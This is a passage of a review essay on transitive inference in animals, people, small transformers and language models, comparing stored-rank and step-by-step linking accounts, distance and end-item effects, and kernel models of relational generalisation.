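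Monkeys can also rearrange an order they have learned without relearning it from scratch. In *Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences*, Wen, Neumann and colleagues (2025) taught monkeys to choose five objects in a set order and changed the background whenever the order changed. The monkeys could assign the objects to new positions, which would be difficult if they had learned only which object follows which.

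### Is the line spatial?

Supporters of this view often say that animals code order spatially. The weakest version of this claim is only that items behave like points on a line, so animals confuse nearby items more easily than distant ones. A stronger version is that the brain uses some of the same mechanisms for order as for physical space.

Evidence for the weaker claim comes from the 2013 study, in which monkeys learned nine-picture lists in the pair task by training on all 36 pairs. The researchers converted each monkey's accuracy on a pair into a distance between the two pictures, much as one can estimate how different two weights feel from how often people confuse them. Whichever picture the researchers measured from, the others fell at roughly equal intervals along a line.

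Reward could also produce the same line. When an animal practises every pair in a nine-item list, A is correct in all 8 of its pairs, B in 7, C in 6, and so on down to I, which is never correct, so the items are evenly spaced in how often they are rewarded. The monkeys also showed a distance effect the first time they saw each pair. This rules out memory for pairs as the explanation, but the monkeys could still have learned a value for each item from the other pairs.

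The same difficulty affects the evidence from the brain. In *Learned Representation of Implied Serial Order in Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Munoz, Jensen and colleagues (2020) made 142 recordings from 117 neurons while two monkeys learned new lists of seven pictures. The neurons were in a region towards the back of the brain that helps direct attention in space. For each pair of pictures, they noted the symbolic distance and the joint rank, which is the sum of the two ranks. B and F, at ranks 2 and 6, have a distance of 4 and a joint rank of 8. Together, the two numbers identify the pair, since (8 + 4)/2 = 6 and (8 − 4)/2 = 2.

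Firing rates varied with both the distance between the pictures in the list and their joint rank. Most neurons fired more when the pictures were further apart, while different neurons fired most at different joint ranks. In most neurons, joint rank explained more of the variation in firing than distance did. This surprised the researchers because joint rank poorly predicts how accurately a monkey will choose. Both signals developed over roughly the first 250 trials with a new list, as the monkey learned it, and then remained stable.

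Before learning, when each picture appeared alone, the neurons didn't reliably distinguish between individual pictures. Some did during the first 250 trials with pairs, and the difference in firing disappeared once accuracy levelled off. Munoz and colleagues interpret this as a temporary signal of rank. But the test compared only the pictures that made each neuron fire most and least, so they infer the connection to rank from the timing.

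They also argue that reward doesn't explain the results. Whether the monkey chose correctly had little effect on firing (an effect size of at most 0.04, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for distance and joint rank). The monkeys were no more likely to choose a picture again when choosing it had led to a reward than when it hadn't.

These checks show that the neurons weren't simply responding to success on the current trial, but they don't rule out a signal of learned value. The monkeys had practised all 21 pairs, so a neuron that tracked how often each picture was correct would also have tracked its rank. The recordings therefore fit a value scale in parietal cortex about as well as they fit an ordering.

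Neurons that fire most for a middle rank might be more informative. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* (2026) describes two codes found in the brain. Some neurons fire at a rate that reflects an item's rank, and others fire only for one rank and a few close to it. A neuron that fires most for the fourth of seven items doesn't look like an ordinary reward signal, though it could still be tuned to an intermediate value.

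### Rankings that are stable but wrong

Errors can reveal more about an ordering than correct answers do. A learner that gets every pair right will be consistent even if it has only memorised the pairs, because the true order is consistent. Unrelated errors would soon produce loops, in which the learner prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Eight items make 28 pairs, and there are about 268 million ways to answer them. Only 40,320 of those, or about 1 in 6,700, fit any ranking. If a learner makes many errors and its answers still fit one ranking, the errors must have a common cause, and the obvious candidate is a single scale on which some items are out of place.

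Liu, Wang and Luo (2026), in *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, found this pattern in most participants. They asked 77 people to imagine that eight pictures were films and judge the films' popularity. During learning, participants made no choices and saw only 8 of the 28 pairs, four times each, with bars showing how much more one film had earned than the other. They then judged which film was more popular in all 28 pairs, ten times each, without feedback.

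Eight people got most of their answers right on every pair. Of the other 69 people, 64 each gave answers that perfectly fitted a single incorrect ranking, which differed from person to person. Errors were also stable, with 54 of the 69 getting at least one pair wrong all ten times.

The design helps explain where these rankings came from. The eight pairs link the films in a ring, so anyone who remembered every difference could work out the full order, but remembering only which film did better was not enough. For example, the third and fourth films both lost to the seventh, by 4 and 3 units respectively. Without those numbers, people couldn't tell which of the two ranked higher. They got this pair right 67% of the time on average, but some were consistently right and others consistently wrong. They seem to have supplied the missing order themselves and kept to it.

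Liu and colleagues compared the participants with simulations of several models, including Q-learning and versions of betaQ and betasort adapted to the task. The simulated learners got the overall order mostly right but made scattered errors that were inconsistent with one another. Liu and colleagues therefore group betasort with the models that treat items as independent values, despite its implicit updating. They conclude that people build a complete ranking early and make their judgments of individual pairs fit it.

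The results support a slightly weaker conclusion. Liu and colleagues argue that lapses of attention can't explain the rankings, because lapses would affect each pair separately. That is true of lapses during the test, but a lapse during learning could leave a person with the wrong number for a film, and someone who compares fixed numbers will still be consistent. The study does show convincingly that most people used a single scale. Reward history can't have produced it, since nobody earned anything by choosing a film. The instructions probably encouraged it, because all films can be ranked by popularity.

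The brain evidence is weaker. In a second experiment, 27 people learned the films' order in the same way while the researchers measured the magnetic fields from their brains, and 26 of them formed consistent but wrong rankings. After learning, films that were close in a person's own ranking produced similar patterns of brain activity about 0.7 seconds after a picture appeared. These patterns matched the person's own ranking better than other people's. But the main effect was only just significant (*p* = 0.041). It was no longer significant when the researchers included three people they had excluded for poor learning, or when they didn't subtract the activity measured before learning.

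Monkeys also form rankings that nothing in the task supports. Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, gave three monkeys sets of five pictures that had no order. In some sessions, a picture was more likely to earn food the longer it had gone unchosen, so the best policy was to choose all five equally. The monkeys still favoured some pictures in a consistent order, and two of the three carried that order over to new pairs. Q-learning formed an order when rewards were random, but not under the schedule that favoured equal choice. The monkeys' order wasn't a record of which pictures had earned food. It may not have been an inference about rank either, since a monkey that just liked some pictures more would also choose consistently.

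### Positions or values?

If each item has one number and the animal picks the item with the higher number, it may not matter whether we call that number a position or a value. Jensen and colleagues conceded in 2013 that the difference becomes "semantic" if reward theorists allow items to have associative strengths with some uncertainty. One model in the 2019 review by Jensen and colleagues adapts the Elo system for rating chess players. It gives each item a score, then raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with larger changes when the result is surprising. Jensen and colleagues count it as a model of ordering, but the score serves as both the item's rank and the learner's preference for it. The model reproduced the distance and end-item effects, although it did worse than the monkey on many novel pairs.

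A bigger reward for choosing D should raise D's value but not its position in the ordering. The most direct way to test whether animals choose by value or by position is therefore to change the reward sizes without changing which item in each pair is correct. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019), in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, found that monkeys still chose correctly when the reward sizes favoured the wrong order.

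Another test is whether new information about one pair changes choices between other items. Paxton, in *Evolution of social cognition and the cognitive bases of transitive inference*, reports that monkeys joined two seven-item lists into one after training on a single linking pair. A theory that gives each item a separate reward value would not predict this. The theory could add a rule that also changes the values of the other items, but those values would then no longer depend only on each item's own rewards, and the theory would differ from an internal ordering in little more than name.

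Individual animals may also differ in whether they rely on reward values to make transitive choices. According to Drake University, where Olga Lazareva has her laboratory, damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, impaired these choices only in pigeons that weren't relying on reward values. Averaging the results of all the pigeons would hide this difference.

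## The case for linking pairs step by step, and the reversed distance effect

A learner with item values or an internal ordering can compare B and D directly. A learner that links pairs step by step has to work through the connecting pairs at test, and every step takes time and can go wrong.

Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. Both steps from B to D succeed about 90% of the time, but six steps all succeed only about 74% of the time. A learner that guesses whenever the chain breaks would be right 95% of the time at distance 2 and 87% of the time at distance 6. Step-by-step linking therefore predicts slower and less accurate choices at larger distances. This reversed distance effect is the opposite of what accounts based on values or positions predict.

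People can link pairs when they have to. *Inferior parietal cortex represents relational structures for explicit transitive inference* describes this as deliberate reasoning that takes seconds or minutes and depends on working memory. It distinguishes this reasoning from the preference for B over D that people and animals acquire through reward. It is harder to tell which of the two a learner is relying on.

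### What each process predicts

Russin and colleagues published the most detailed attempt in November 2026. They wrote both processes as short programs. The stored-rank program subtracts one rank from the other and adds random noise, so the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*d*/σ), where *d* is the symbolic distance, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

The linking program starts at one of the two items, picks a direction at random and walks along the given pairs. It stops when it reaches the other item or the end of the series. If it reaches the end, the other item must lie on the other side. It has a limited number of steps, drawn at random from one to five, and guesses if it runs out. It reads the answer for neighbours straight from the list. For a nine-item series with no questions about the two end items, and with σ set to 3, the two programs should score as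 follows:

| Distance | Stored ranks | Linking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% |
| 4 | 91% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 78% |
| 6 | 98% | 75% |

The linking column falls slowly because half the walks start in the wrong direction, and those walks get shorter as the items move apart. Widely separated items sit near the ends of the series, so a walk in the wrong direction soon reaches the end. If the program may take at most three steps, this effect dominates, and accuracy falls from 77% at distance 2 to 67% at distance 4, then rises to 75% at distance 6. So linking predicts a steady reversed effect only for a learner that can take enough steps.

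A learner could also read the whole list, rank everything in it and then compare ranks, which would produce the usual distance effect on new material. Russin and colleagues argue that this takes too much work. With nine items, it means reading eight pairs and making one comparison, whereas going directly from one inner item to another takes under three steps on average. But that comparison holds only if each list is used for one question. In their experiment, each new list came up about eight times, so by the same count, ranking it once would have taken fewer operations (16, against at least 21 for linking). People linked anyway, presumably because holding seven new ranks in memory takes effort, which the calculation leaves out.

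### Both effects in the same people

In that experiment, forty people learned a group of aliens' preferences among seven pictured objects, which had one fixed order. Each of the 100 training questions compared two neighbours in that order. On most trials, people could work out the answer from a row of clues, each showing one picture above a less preferred one. They then took two tests. In the memory test, grey boxes hid the clues. The other test used new pictures and clues that gave their whole order, with an extra picture at each end so that no question involved an end item.

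On the memorised order, the fitted statistical model estimates a typical person's accuracy at about 74% for neighbours and 92% at distance 6. On the new orders, accuracy falls from about 94% for neighbours to 70% at distance 6. Response times differed even more. With new pictures, people took about 5 seconds for neighbours and 15 seconds for the most distant pair. With memorised pictures, they took between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds, and distance made no reliable difference.

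Only 22 of the 40 people individually showed both of the average accuracy patterns, rising with distance on the memorised order and falling with distance on the new ones. But 39 of the 40 took longer to respond at larger distances on the new orders, so response time looks like the better sign of linking in people.

Most people seem to have changed methods during the 100 training trials, going from working out the order to knowing it. The experimenters put extra pictures between the two neighbours, so that some questions needed more clues than others. In the first 50 trials, people made more errors when they had more clues to combine. In the last 50, they were accurate regardless of the number of clues, though still somewhat slower when there were more. On the few trials with hidden clues, accuracy rose from 53% to 86% over the same period.

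### Networks and language models

Russin and colleagues then built small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained ten of them to write out linking steps before answering, and afterwards trained them on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items. These networks showed the usual distance effect on the fixed order and the reverse effect on new orders. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) also reports the usual effect in small transformers.

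The reversal is less impressive than it sounds, because training had taught the networks to link pairs. It also depended on what the networks wrote down. In one variant, they recorded the conclusion reached so far instead of the pair they had just read, and needed slightly *fewer* steps for distant items. So even a network built to reason in steps won't necessarily show a reversed distance effect.

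Language models are a fairer test, since nobody trained them for this experiment. The researchers tested 22 open models, released in 2024 and 2025, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. To test stored knowledge, they asked about five real-world rankings, such as countries by population, without showing any comparisons. To test new relations, they made up a ranking (eleven people by height, for example), listed its ten adjacent pairs in shuffled order, and asked about the inner seven items. Four models did no better than chance on stored knowledge. Fifteen of the other 18 showed the usual distance effect on stored knowledge and the reverse on new relations.

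That count comes from answers the models gave immediately, without writing out reasoning, and it is weaker evidence of linking than it first appears. Russin and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy across distances 1 to 6. A model that reads off the listed pairs and guesses the rest, without linking any pairs, also produces a downward line. If it scored 95% on neighbours and 50% on the rest, the line would fall by about 6 percentage points per unit of distance.

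The models' written reasoning is more convincing evidence of linking because the steps are visible in the text. Russin and colleagues let the models write up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured how many they needed to get close to their best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models, new relations took more tokens than stored knowledge, and distant pairs took more than near ones. The researchers also counted the inferences in two models' reasoning. A question at distance *d* requires *d* − 1 combinations of two comparisons, and within 512 tokens both models had written at least 90% of the required combinations at every distance.

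### When the list contradicts what the learner knows

A learner that has both a stored order and a list to reason from may get a different answer from each. In a second experiment, 99 people read eight statements ranking nine animals by weight and said which of two animals was heavier *according to the statements*. One group got true statements, and the other got shuffled ones in which a dog might outweigh a horse.

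People with true statements took a median of 1.9 seconds and did better at larger distances, but most of them probably weren't reading the statements. People with shuffled statements took 10.3 seconds and did worse at larger distances. At distances of 2 or more, they were right 83% to 87% of the time when the shuffled list happened to match reality for the two animals, but only 56% to 61% when it didn't, which is not far above chance. The lower figures include anyone who ignored the instructions and answered from knowledge. More people in the shuffled group also gave up or scored at chance, but the difference between the groups remained when Russin and colleagues put the chance-level scorers back in.

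A newly learned order interfered less. After the alien experiment, the same 40 people saw the pictures they had memorised, with clues that reversed the learned order. They followed the clues 72.5% of the time, and less often when the pictures were further apart in that order.

The language models showed a similar conflict, even though they were instructed to use only the comparisons given. Russin and colleagues tested each of the 22 models on five real-world orders, for 110 combinations in all. In 81 of them, the model was more accurate when the list matched the real order than when it reversed that order. Reasoning usually helped, raising accuracy on reversed lists by at least 10 percentage points in 89 of the 110 combinations when the model could write 1,024 tokens.

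Stored knowledge can also get into the reasoning itself. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct received a list that ranked the populations of US states backwards. It built two correct chains but reached the wrong answer because it joined them with a true comparison that wasn't on the list, that Texas has more people than Kansas. In another case, a different model reached the right conclusion in its reasoning and then gave the opposite answer.

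### Disabling one process at a time

If stored ranks and linking are separate processes, researchers should be able to damage either one and leave the other working. Russin and colleagues tried this in their small transformers and in the language model Qwen3-32B.

To find the rank direction, they rescaled the network's activity so that it varied equally in all directions, then took the direction most closely related to each item's rank in the familiar order. They damaged stored ranks by erasing every item's position along that direction, at every layer, in the question, the list and the reasoning. To damage linking, they found the attention heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons while the network reasoned, and replaced the output of these heads with its average, which removes whatever the heads had read. They did this to 2 of the 32 heads in each small network and 32 of the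 4,096 in Qwen3-32B.

| Intervention | Memorised comparisons, answered directly | New or reversed lists, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Much less accurate | Largely unaffected |
| Disable the heads that read the list | Little or no change | Much less accurate |

Both kinds of network showed this pattern. Erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect. In the small networks, erasing the rank direction also removed the bias towards the familiar order when the list reversed that order. These results are good evidence that the two processes use largely separate mechanisms, and stronger evidence than a distance effect alone could provide.

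The evidence that the rank direction holds the order is stronger for the small networks than for the language model. When the researchers flipped the direction in the small networks, their answers flipped and accuracy fell below chance. When the researchers wrote a random order along it, direct answers moved towards that order. In Qwen3-32B, flipping the direction only pushed accuracy towards chance, and writing a new order had a slight effect. So the language model's direct answers depend on the rank direction, but the model may also store information about order elsewhere.

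The damage to linking has a rough human parallel. Russin and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region important for working memory, could not put names in order when the premises were presented in scrambled order.

### A drug that impairs recall

Linking pairs step by step requires remembering them. In *When Memory Fails, Intuition Reigns* (Frank, O'Reilly and Curran, 2006), people took midazolam, a sedative that impairs recall, before learning a five-item series. If they had been choosing between B and D by recalling BC and CD, midazolam should have made them worse at it, but they did better than people who hadn't taken the drug.

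The study had 11 people in each group, and the improvement on novel pairs was only modestly significant (*p* = 0.03), so the study doesn't establish that forgetting helps. It is better evidence that people can learn to prefer B by trial and error without linking pairs they remember.

The drug's effect on the brain is more controversial. Frank, O'Reilly and Curran (2008), in *Midazolam, hippocampal function, and transitive inference*, propose that it disrupted the hippocampus and left people to rely on the striatum, a structure involved in learning from reward. They were replying to Greene (2007), who objected in *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus* that midazolam might act on other regions, might not shut down the hippocampus and might affect more than deliberate memory. *The Neuropharmacology of Implicit Learning*, a review, accepts that other causes are possible but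 finds the hippocampal explanation consistent with other evidence. The behavioural result doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

Russin and colleagues had their networks reason while learning a fixed order, and imitated the drug by disabling the heads that read the list. The networks then learned the order better, as measured on novel pairs, but became worse at reasoning about new lists. Perhaps a learner that can work out each answer has less need to store the order.

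The simulation is fragile, though. The researchers chose two training settings after looking at three of the ten networks, although six of the other seven showed the same improvement. Disabling random heads hurt reasoning about as much, and also improved some of the novel pairs. The parallel with the brain is also awkward, because the hippocampus can't straightforwardly correspond to both the rank direction and the list-reading heads. Russin and colleagues compare erasing the rank direction to damaging a rat's hippocampus, which can impair inferences about a learned order, and disabling the list-reading heads to giving midazolam, which may also act by disrupting the hippocampus.

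### Why animals haven't shown the reversed effect

Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown a reversed distance effect. In the experiments so far, animals have behaved like people answering from memory, which counts against linking as the explanation and agrees with the results of the midazolam study.

It is weaker evidence about whether animals *could* link pairs, because the usual experiment gives them little reason to. A pigeon may see the same four pairs thousands of times, and nothing at test reminds it of them. Russin and colleagues found that this kind of training leads networks to store ranks. They trained networks on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order came up. Networks that mostly saw a few orders memorised those and reasoned poorly about new ones. Networks that saw all the orders about equally often reasoned well about new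 ones but did not memorise those they had seen. Networks trained between these extremes learned to do both.

The monkeys at Columbia learned many lists, often a new one every session, but at test they saw only two pictures, without the pairs that connected them. A closer match to the human experiment would keep all the adjacent pairs on the screen, use new pictures every time and measure how long the monkey looks before choosing. Russin and colleagues suggest nonhuman primates as candidates for such work.

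### GPT-4o and the animals' version of the task

An earlier study, *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), found something close to the opposite in GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced with far stronger models. The study aimed to show that methods from animal research can reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

In their first experiment, the prompt listed the six adjacent pairs of a seven-item order and then asked about two of the items. The items were animals in true order of size, animals in reversed order, or strings of random characters. GPT-4o averaged 97% on the true order, 92% on random strings and 78% on the reversed order. It did best on the listed pairs, but among the unlisted pairs, accuracy rose with the distance between the items. GPT-4o therefore showed the usual distance effect on relations in its prompt, whereas most of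 the models Russin and colleagues tested showed the reverse.

The choice of test pairs could explain much of this. Rane and colleagues asked about every pair, including those with an end item. In a seven-item list, two of the five pairs at distance 2 include an end item, and so do both pairs at distance 5. A model that recognised the end items and guessed on the other pairs would score 70% at distance 2 and 100% at distance 5. If it also read off the answers to the listed pairs, it would score 86% overall, not far below GPT-4o's 92% on random strings. Russin and colleagues left out the items near the ends because they had noticed that some models did better there.

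The order of the pairs in the prompt may also matter. If a prompt gives them in series order, a model can prefer the item that appears earlier, and distant items will be easier to tell apart. Russin and colleagues scrambled their lists, which should prevent this. Real-world knowledge probably helped GPT-4o with animals in their true order, but it can't explain the distance effect with random strings.

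The second experiment copied the animals' task. On each trial, GPT-4o chose between two unrelated words and received feedback on whether its choice was correct. The seven words formed a hidden order, and each adjacent pair appeared ten times over 60 trials. GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials. On novel pairs it scored 40%, which Rane and colleagues treat as roughly chance, and its accuracy did not depend on how far apart the words were in the order.

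*Position* concludes that GPT-4o lacked a general ability for transitive inference. A more cautious conclusion is that it didn't treat the words as an ordered series. No word such as "bigger" indicated that the pairs were related, and the feedback, like food rewards, didn't make B the right answer against D. Remembering the trained pairs would be enough to produce these scores. It's also unclear which pairs the test included, because the version of *Position* submitted for review says the test used words away from the ends but reports distances up to 6, and only the two end items are 6 apart.

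Geerts and colleagues found a mechanism that would produce this failure. They trained small transformers on adjacent pairs listed in the input, and those that failed on inner novel pairs had developed an induction circuit. In this circuit, one set of attention heads links each pair to the label that follows it, and another set finds the earlier copy of the pair in question and copies its label. This doesn't work for a novel pair, because it has no earlier copy. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o in this way, so it is unknown whether it did the same.

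A hint about the order can help. Geerts and colleagues also gave seven language models lists of relations and told them to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. The models could answer only yes or no. The number line worked better than the circle for all but the smallest model, especially when the list didn't match real-world knowledge. An obvious follow-up would be to repeat the trial-by-trial task with a current model, with and without a hint that the words form an order, and to vary whether the model can write out its reasoning. If the hint alone raised the score on novel pairs, GPT-4o's 40% would reflect how it interpreted the task more than its ability to link pairs.

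The comparison with animals is also loose, because training changes a pigeon's brain, whereas GPT-4o was only shown its training trials in the prompt. A closer equivalent would be to fine-tune a model on the adjacent pairs and then test it without any training trials in the prompt.

### Written reasoning over longer distances

Writing out the steps should help a model handle distances not seen in training, since a long chain is made of the same small steps as a short one. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, find that whether it helps depends on the shape of the task. They call a task *deep* if each problem takes many steps and *broad* if it contains many different problems.

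Some language models were fine-tuned to write a proof before judging whether a statement in formal logic was true, and others to answer directly. All were trained on statements with shorter proofs and tested on statements with longer ones. Writing proofs generally helped on broad, shallow problem sets, but it hurt on narrow, deep ones, by as much as 50 percentage points for one 7-billion-parameter model. A common failure was to keep writing without reaching an answer.

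To see why, Tong and colleagues built a simpler task and gave it to one-layer transformers. Symbols form *B* branches, each a chain of *D* symbols. The network receives two symbols and outputs whether the first leads to the second. Training uses pairs up to a certain distance apart, and testing uses pairs farther apart. Networks that first listed the symbols in the second symbol's branch stayed accurate on the farther pairs regardless of the number of branches. For networks that answered directly, accuracy on those pairs fell roughly in proportion to 1/*B*², because they had learned patterns specific to the training pairs.

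Doubling a network's width doubled the length of chain it could learn when it answered directly, but increased that length by a factor of only about 1.4 when it wrote out the branch. A longer branch means more text, which makes the one symbol that settles the question harder to pick out.

A single ranking of goals would be one long branch, which is the narrow and deep case where direct answers should do well. The experiment supports this only loosely, because the networks could succeed by learning which symbols belong together, without learning which comes first. Whenever the right answer was "no", the two symbols came from different branches, so the networks never had to reject a pair from the same branch in the wrong order. The networks also copied a fixed style of reasoning, whereas many current models develop their own through reinforcement learning and may have learned when to stop.

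A model's written reasoning may not reliably show whether it is linking pairs. In the logic experiments, Tong and colleagues checked the written proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step, and found that models sometimes gave the right answer after an invalid proof.

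## What distance and end-item effects can and cannot show

Researchers often treat the distance effect as a sign of an internal ordering. In *Cognitive mechanisms of transitive inference*, people responded faster to novel pairs whose items were further apart in the series. The researchers concluded that people weren't applying inference rules one after another, which would have taken longer for distant pairs, and that they had formed a single representation of the whole series. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the result doesn't establish the second, because ordinary regression with no built-in order also produces the distance effect and usually the end-item effect.

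### Fitting differences between scores

In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) applied least squares, the method used to fit a straight line to scattered points, to the standard task. The method assumes nothing about transitivity or serial order, yet it got novel pairs right and showed a distance effect. Terrace and Jensen are among the co-authors, so the result comes from the group that has argued hardest for an internal ordering.

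In a simple version, each item has an unknown score, and the learner predicts the outcome of a trial by subtracting one score from the other. The target for the correct item's score minus the incorrect item's is 1. The four adjacent pairs then give four equations: A − B = 1, B − C = 1, C − D = 1 and D − E = 1. Many sets of scores satisfy these, because adding the same amount to all five leaves the differences unchanged. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. B's score is then 2 higher than D's and 3 higher than E's, so if noise affects each choice, accuracy rises with distance.

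A learner that averages each item's rewards can't separate B from D, but the regression can because it fits the differences between scores. B's score has to be 1 below A's and 1 above C's, and D's has to be 1 below C's. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's must be higher than C's, so the learner doesn't need to be told that the relation is transitive.

Geerts and colleagues give the same explanation for why training only on regression problems (50,000 of them, with 12 example points each) let their small transformers solve inner novel pairs.

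### The conjunctivity factor

Some of a network's units may respond to a combination of items, such as B next to C, rather than to each item separately. What the network learns through those units doesn't carry over to other pairs. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* and found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how a broad class of models behaves on the task.

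The basic model is a network that learns only its output weights, while its first layer stays random and fixed. When these weights start at zero, gradient descent finds the smallest ones that fit the training pairs. Mathematicians call this a kernel model because its output depends only on how similar its internal responses to different inputs are. For pairs of unrelated items, the similarity takes one of three values, depending on whether the two pairs are identical, share an item in the same position, or have nothing in common.

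A network represents two identical pairs more similarly than two pairs with no items in common. Let *s* be the fraction of this extra similarity that remains when two pairs share only one item. *s* is 0.5 if the network codes the two items in a pair separately, and 0 if it gives every pair its own code. The conjunctivity factor, α = 1 − 2*s*, is therefore 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is about 0.15 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative.

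### The five-item series worked through

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extend this theory and set out the equations. For five items they are short enough to solve by hand. Number the adjacent pairs 1 to 4, starting with A and B, and let *a*(*j*) be how strongly the network has to learn pair *j*. If nothing penalises large weights, then

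*a*(*j*) − *s*[*a*(*j* − 1) + *a*(*j* + 1)] = 1, with *a*(0) = *a*(5) = 0

The 1 on the right is the target output. The minus sign is there because neighbouring pairs interfere with each other. B loses to A but beats C, so learning the first pair makes the second harder. The rank of item *j* is then

*r*(*j*) = *s*[*a*(*j*) − *a*(*j* − 1)]

which is the strength of the pair the item wins minus the strength of the pair it loses, multiplied by *s*. On a novel pair, the output is the difference between the two ranks.

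At α = 0, the four strengths are 4, 6, 6 and 4. The rank of A is 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2, the rank of B is 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1, and so on down to −2 for E, the same scores as before. At α = 0.2, the strengths are about 2.27, 3.18, 3.18 and 2.27. Other values of α give the following ranks:

| α | A | B | C | D | E | B against D | Any trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
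| 0.15 | 1.08 | 0.46 | 0 | −0.46 | −1.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.91 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.36 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output for trained pairs stays at 1 because the network also has a memory for each trained pair, which supplies whatever the ranks don't. At α = 0.2, the ranks supply 0.55 of the output for A against B and 0.36 for B against C. At α = 1, the network has only pair memory, so it gets every trained pair right but chooses at chance between B and D.

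At α = 0.2, the end-item effect appears as a wider gap between A and B than between B and C. The gap is wider because A gains from one pair and never loses, while B gains from one pair and loses from another. Among novel pairs at distance 2, the output is 0.91 for A against C but 0.73 for B against D.

Outputs for novel pairs also grow with distance, to 1.27 for A against D and 1.82 for A against E, but both pairs include an end item, which could explain the increase. A seven-item series allows comparisons without end items. At α = 0.2, its ranks are about 0.98, 0.47, 0.19, 0, −0.19, −0.47 and −0.98. The output is 0.47 for B against D, 0.65 for B against E and 0.93 for B against F, so the distance effect doesn't depend on the end items.

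At α = 0 the ranks are evenly spaced and the end-item effect disappears, if the network fits the training pairs exactly. Penalising large weights brings the effect back, and so does a different learning rule. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* describes such a rule, applied to a single simulated neuron with a separate code for each of ten items. Whenever the neuron failed to rank two neighbours correctly by a set margin, the rule moved their scores apart. Ordering all ten items took about 94 corrections on average, and by then the scores were more widely spaced at the ends, because corrections always pushed the end items outwards but pushed the middle items both ways.

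The table also contains an exception to the distance effect. At α = 0.2, the network does worse on B against D than on the trained pairs, even though B and D are further apart, because pair memory helps only with pairs the network has practised. According to the equations, the exception occurs whenever α is above about 0.13. An experimenter who compares trained pairs with novel ones can therefore miss a real distance effect, so it is safer to compare novel pairs with each other.

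Pigeons don't seem to have had this problem. *Transitive Inference Formation in Pigeons* (von Fersen, Wynne and colleagues, 1991), which introduced value transfer, reports that four birds chose B over D 87.5% of the time, higher than their accuracy on some of the trained pairs. If accuracy follows the size of the output, a kernel model would need an α below 0.13 to match them.

All of this assumes that the network's hidden layer stays fixed. Lippl and colleagues found that networks in the "rich regime", where the hidden layer changes substantially during training, did poorly on novel pairs. These networks also tend towards small weights, but this includes the hidden weights, which leads them to store the training pairs in a local code that isn't transitive. A network trained from scratch therefore won't necessarily generalise like a regression. It can still get novel pairs right, as Geerts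 and colleagues found with small transformers trained on one fixed order. The fixed-layer assumption is more realistic for fine-tuning, which trains an existing network further and often changes its weights very little.

### Training on a circle

Some sets of training pairs don't fit any ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, whether rock is the right choice depends on the other option. Psychologists call the abstract version transverse patterning. In *Hippocampal activity during the transverse patterning task declines with cognitive competence*, people learned that a blue disk beat a yellow one, yellow beat red, and red beat blue. With three items, every possible pair is used in training, so none is left to test generalisation. A circle of seven items has 14 novel pairs that can be used for this.

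When the training pairs form a circle, each item wins one of its pairs and loses the other, so the regression gives all the items the same rank. A network with α = 0 can't learn any of the pairs. With a higher α, it can memorise all of them, but it chooses at chance on novel pairs.

Von Fersen's pigeons behaved much like the second kind of network. When the experimenters closed the seven-item series into a circle, one of the four birds stopped responding, and only two of the others scored above chance on the trained pairs. Those two scored 50% on three novel pairs and between 38% and 54% on four more. The end-item effect also disappeared, as expected in a series with no ends. Von Fersen and colleagues mention a chimpanzee in an earlier experiment that also learned a circular series but then couldn't choose between items in novel pairs.

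A learner that masters a circular set of pairs must be using something besides a single ranking, but this doesn't show that it was memorizing individual pairs beforehand. The pigeons had been through more than 600 sessions by then, and they may have turned to rote learning only because no single ranking fits a circle.

### A ranking with one exception

Real preferences and contests are often mostly transitive, with a few loops. Cheng and Lippl designed a task for this case, called transitive inference with exceptions. In the basic version, the network learns nine items, A to I, from the eight adjacent pairs plus one pair that breaks the order, in which F beats D. Since D also beats E and E beats F, the middle three items form a loop. A, B and C remain in order above the loop, and G, H and I below it.

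A sensible learner would presumably treat the exception as local and still choose A over C, or C over G. Cheng and Lippl checked this assumption on starting hands in Texas hold'em poker, where one hand can be favored to beat a second, the second to beat a third, and the third to beat the first. In most of the cases they sampled, hands above such a loop tended to beat hands below it.

The network again combines ranks with a memory for trained pairs. At α = 0 it has only the ranks, so it gives D, E and F the same rank. That leaves the rest of the order intact but makes the loop impossible to learn. At α = 1 it memorises the loop and can't generalise. In between, the ranks do something less obvious (these values assume no penalty on large weights):

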